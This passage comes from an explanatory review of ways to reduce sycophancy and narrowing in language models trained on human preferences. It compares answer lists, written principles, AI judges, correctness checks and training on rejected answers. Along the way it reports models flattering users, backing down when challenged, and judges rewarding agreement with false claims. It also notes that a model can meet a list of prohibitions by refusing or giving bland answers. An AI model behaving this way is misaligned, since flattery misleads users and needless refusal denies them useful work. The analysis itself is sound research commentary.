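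Asking for a list would help just as much if narrow example answers had caused the narrowing, so the success of these prompts doesn't confirm Zhang and colleagues' view that raters' taste for typical text caused it. Someone also still has to choose from the list, and if users pick the most familiar joke and the developer trains on their choices, the next model will learn the same preference.

### Written principles and automatic checks

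A developer can also stop asking people which answer they like. With Constitutional AI, for example, the developer can write a principle against flattery. Papadatos and Freedman's results give some indirect support for avoiding human ratings. The second reward model they tested, Starling-RM, was trained only on AI-generated preferences, and selecting answers with it reduced sycophancy. They suggest that this may be because the training data lacked direct human bias, but also that the model may have been too small to learn to favour sycophancy.

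However, a principle's effect depends on how well the judge applies it, and the AI judges in Bharadwaj's tests favoured sycophantic answers. An instruction against flattery might correct this, but a judge can't penalise a subtle endorsement it doesn't recognise.

Rewards based on automatic checks don't need a judge. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a check rewards agreement with a false claim, the check is faulty and a developer can fix it, whereas a reward model that does so may be accurately reproducing its raters' preferences. Training on correctness worked in Wen's experiments, but approval barely rose or even fell, which may hurt a developer commercially. More importantly, no program can check whether a poem is original, so a developer who uses checks for mathematics still needs another reward for work that can't be checked this way.

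### Learning what people reject

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should ask raters what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. "Better" combines qualities such as accuracy, tone and detail, and the right balance depends on who is asking. A comparison reduces these qualities to one choice, and raters can easily mistake agreement with the user for quality. A wrong capital city is an error for every user, and anyone can check it in an atlas. Each new prohibition also rules out more answers without readmitting any, so Cheng expects that enough prohibitions would leave only acceptable answers.

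The paper has no experiments of its own and relies on other people's results. By Cheng's account, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model trained only by penalising wrong solutions did as well on mathematics as models trained with standard methods. But an answer key identified the wrong solutions, so this is evidence for checkable rewards and little evidence about asking people what they reject. Cheng also cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude, trained with written principles, is less sycophantic than other models. But in one of Sharma's main tests, Claude 1.3 backed down when challenged far more often than GPT-4 did.

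Learning that an answer is bad provides more information than learning that one is good only when bad answers are rarer. If one answer in a thousand is good, learning that a particular answer is good provides about 10 bits of information, and learning that one is bad provides about 0.001. If one in a thousand is bad, the figures are reversed. Prohibitions are therefore efficient where most answers are acceptable and a few are dangerous, but inefficient for finding an original poem among many dull ones.

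Prohibitions may not do much against sycophancy either. A rule against endorsing false claims helps only if the rater knows the claim is false, and Sharma's crowdworkers often didn't. A model can also satisfy a long list of prohibitions by refusing to answer or by writing something bland. Cheng accepts that this approach may not work for creativity, tone and helpfulness, and would keep preference ratings for them. But a rater's taste for pleasant or familiar text matters most when judging those qualities.
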